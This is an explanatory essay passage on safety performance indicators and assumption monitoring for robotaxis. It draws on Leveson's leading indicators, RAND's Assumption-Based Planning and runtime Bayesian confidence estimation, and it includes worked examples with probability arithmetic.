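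A claim can fail while its indicator stays within its threshold, because the indicator may not measure that kind of failure. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) lists checking the safety case's assumptions as one purpose of these indicators.

The standard requires developers to supplement lagging indicators, such as injuries and collisions, with leading indicators that can give earlier warning, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. When developers plan a software update, they must also consider whether the indicators need to change. This requirement is relevant to Waymo's school-bus failure, which began with a software update.

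Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators, called meta-SPIs, to test whether the first layer works. One detects losses that occurred without any first-layer indicator crossing its threshold. Another detects repeated violations after the company has deployed a fix. Waymo's cars would have triggered it when they entered closed freeway lanes again in autumn 2026. A third detects violations that continue after the company has restricted where the cars may drive. Ratiu and colleagues leave validation of the meta-SPIs to future work.

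### Warning signs that come from assumptions

NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson (2015) uses this example in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* to argue that organisations should derive their safety indicators from the assumptions behind a specific design. For each indicator, they should record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it fails.

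The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such checks could find. Both the onboard collision-avoidance system and air traffic control could advise the pilots, so the designers needed a rule for conflicting advice. They assumed that pilots would follow the onboard system, that airlines would train them to do so and that two controllers would be on duty. But the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and one of the airlines had long neglected the training, which apparently nobody was checking. A review of staff rosters and training records could have revealed both problems before the collision.

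Leveson advises engineers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, instead of estimating how likely it is to fail. She points to the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, for which the assumed rate of a failure was one in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the expected number in that time was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was roughly

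0.0052² / 2 ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 in 74,000. Even one failure had only a 0.5 percent chance of happening so soon, so the first should have been enough to make engineers doubt the estimate.

Some of Leveson's terms come from a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions behind a plan and work out which could fail within the planning period. They define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. They choose shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. A robotaxi company could shape its assumption about open roads by getting closure notices directly from road authorities, and hedge by training remote staff to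 guide a car out of a closed lane.

In this method, an assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind a proposed Army doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the nine they list as examples, only the implicit ones arguably met this test. One of these was that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine had no plan in case they were not.

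The evidence for both approaches consists mainly of case studies. Leveson describes a trial of an extension of her hazard-analysis method at a drinking-water plant. The trial identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant was not already using, and managers and staff considered 14 important enough to adopt. They valued the method's results, but this is not evidence that it prevented an accident. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind the aircraft collision-avoidance system without unreasonable effort, though she notes that this is "clearly not scientific proof". Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

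### An example: a road open on the map is open today

Taken literally, this assumption is false whenever a road crew closes a lane that the map still shows as open. A robotaxi company that relies on it is probably making the weaker assumptions that such closures are rare and that the car will recognise them. The record below, which uses an invented company and figures, has a separate column for each.

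| | The map is nearly always current | The car recognises other closures |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Cars encounter a closure missing from the map less than once in 100,000 freeway miles | Cars never enter a closed freeway lane |
| **Why the company believes it** | Road authorities announce planned closures, and last year's logs contain few others | The cars passed tests with cones, signs and police vehicles |
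| **What depends on it** | Choice of route, and how readily the planner moves into an empty lane | Permission to drive on freeways |
| **Contradicting signal** | A car detects cones, barriers or signs closing a lane that is open on the map | A car's logged route runs through a closure in the road authority's records |
| **Threshold** | Eight closures in a week | One entry |
| **Action** | Update the map more often and avoid the freeways with the most missing closures | Keep all cars off freeways until engineers have found the cause and tested the fix on several kinds of closure |

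The threshold of eight depends on how far the fleet drives. At 300,000 freeway miles a week, the claim allows an average of three missing closures. If they occur independently, the chance of eight or more in a week is about 1.2 percent, so the company would get a false alarm roughly once every 84 weeks. If the true rate doubled to six a week, the alarm would take an average of about four weeks to sound. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The company should count each closure once, even if several cars encounter it.

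The signal in the first column has a serious weakness, because an update that makes the software worse at recognising cones will lead the cars to report fewer missing closures, and the map will appear to be improving. Comparing the cars' routes with records from outside the company, as in the second column, avoids this problem. Those records have gaps, particularly for emergency closures, so the company would also want reports from police and road crews.

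In Phoenix, a single Waymo car entered a closed construction zone eight days before five more did. A threshold of one would have prevented the five later entries if the company had detected the first and stopped freeway driving that day. But with this threshold, one unusual closure could suspend freeway service for weeks.

### Estimating confidence while the car drives

Reviewing logs each week is too slow for an assumption that can fail in the middle of a trip. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method for estimating how reliable a car's object detection is while the car is driving. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes back to measurable conditions, including fog, rain, lighting and speed. It combines these conditions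 with the uncertainty in the detector and its training data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities depend on one another.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector is right 98 percent of the time in clear air and 80 percent of the time in dense fog, and that the car's measurements imply a 30 percent chance of dense fog. The probability of a correct detection is then

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.93

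or 93 percent. The network also calculates how uncertain this estimate is. The car could slow down whenever the probability drops too low, even if the detector itself appears confident. This goes further than checking whether the car has left its ODD, since trust in the detector can decline gradually while every condition is still within its limits.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate their method on one component of an automated valet-parking system, so their results provide little evidence about robotaxis in traffic. One of their examples shows why people need to review limits that software has learned. A program derived new ODD boundaries from simulated runs. Under its rules for certain light conditions, a car travelling at between about 44 and 57 km/h is outside the ODD, but a faster car is inside it if the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the faster car is inside the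 ODD only when visibility is below about 2.6 km. These rules may fit the simulated runs, but there is no obvious physical reason why more speed or less visibility would make a car safer.

Other proposals attach indicators to the safety case and calculate them during the trip. *DRSPI* (2022) places them deep in the argument, where a violated claim might give a warning before anybody is hurt. Selva Kumar (2024) develops a framework for monitoring driving systems with several parallel channels.

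### Assumptions that nobody has noticed

The main objection to all of these methods is that people cannot monitor an assumption they haven't noticed. A Bayesian network with no entry for closed roads will produce the same confidence levels on a closed road as on an open one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly criticises industry standards for terminology that emphasises risks from specifically identified hazards, although the cars operate in an open world. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption, though repeating the exercise improves their chances.

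Developers can also monitor general signs of trouble that don't depend on a particular assumption. The most useful is probably a failed prediction. If a car predicts that a person will stay on the pavement and the person walks into the road, something in the model was wrong, whether or not anyone knows what. The drawback is the number of alarms. For example, a fleet might drive 600,000 minutes a day, with an unnoticed hazard in 1 of every 100,000 minutes. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the hazards and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary minutes would raise about five useful alarms and 600 false ones a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 100 hours.

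Near misses are fewer and easier to justify investigating, but engineers have to decide what counts as one. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compares 33 safety metrics using recordings of normal highway driving, collisions and near misses. It warns that accepting a metric without properly justifying its assumptions can be a mistake. A common choice is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A robotaxi driving through an empty construction zone has no near miss by that measure. Staff reports can fill some of the gaps, but Leveson warns that relying mainly on reported events has limited effect, partly because people often don't report errors.

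Outside reviewers may notice what a design team takes for granted. RAND's planners found that they needed insiders to identify an organisation's assumptions, but that outsiders were almost better at suggesting how the world might change. In one exercise, they asked experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and being allowed ten yes-or-no questions about the world before deciding what the Army should do. Their questions showed which possible changes would matter to the plan. A road worker, a school-bus driver and a police officer could likewise list what they would want to know about a robotaxi before letting it drive past them.

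Such reviews take time and require the company to show outsiders parts of its design that it would rather keep secret. Independence is also a matter of degree. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, this person can work for the company. The assessor mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability, rather than searching the streets for something it omits.

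Cautious defaults can protect people even when all of these searches fail. Leveson points out that engineers can often guard against a hazard without knowing everything that might cause it. A car that slows down whenever people are close to its path has more room to stop, whatever makes one of them step out. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h shortens its braking distance by 44 percent. Driving 100 metres at the lower speed takes three seconds longer, so slowing at 20 such places adds a minute to a trip. Stopping for everyone near a crossing, as Salem and colleagues' revised rule requires, would take far more time and could surprise the drivers behind.
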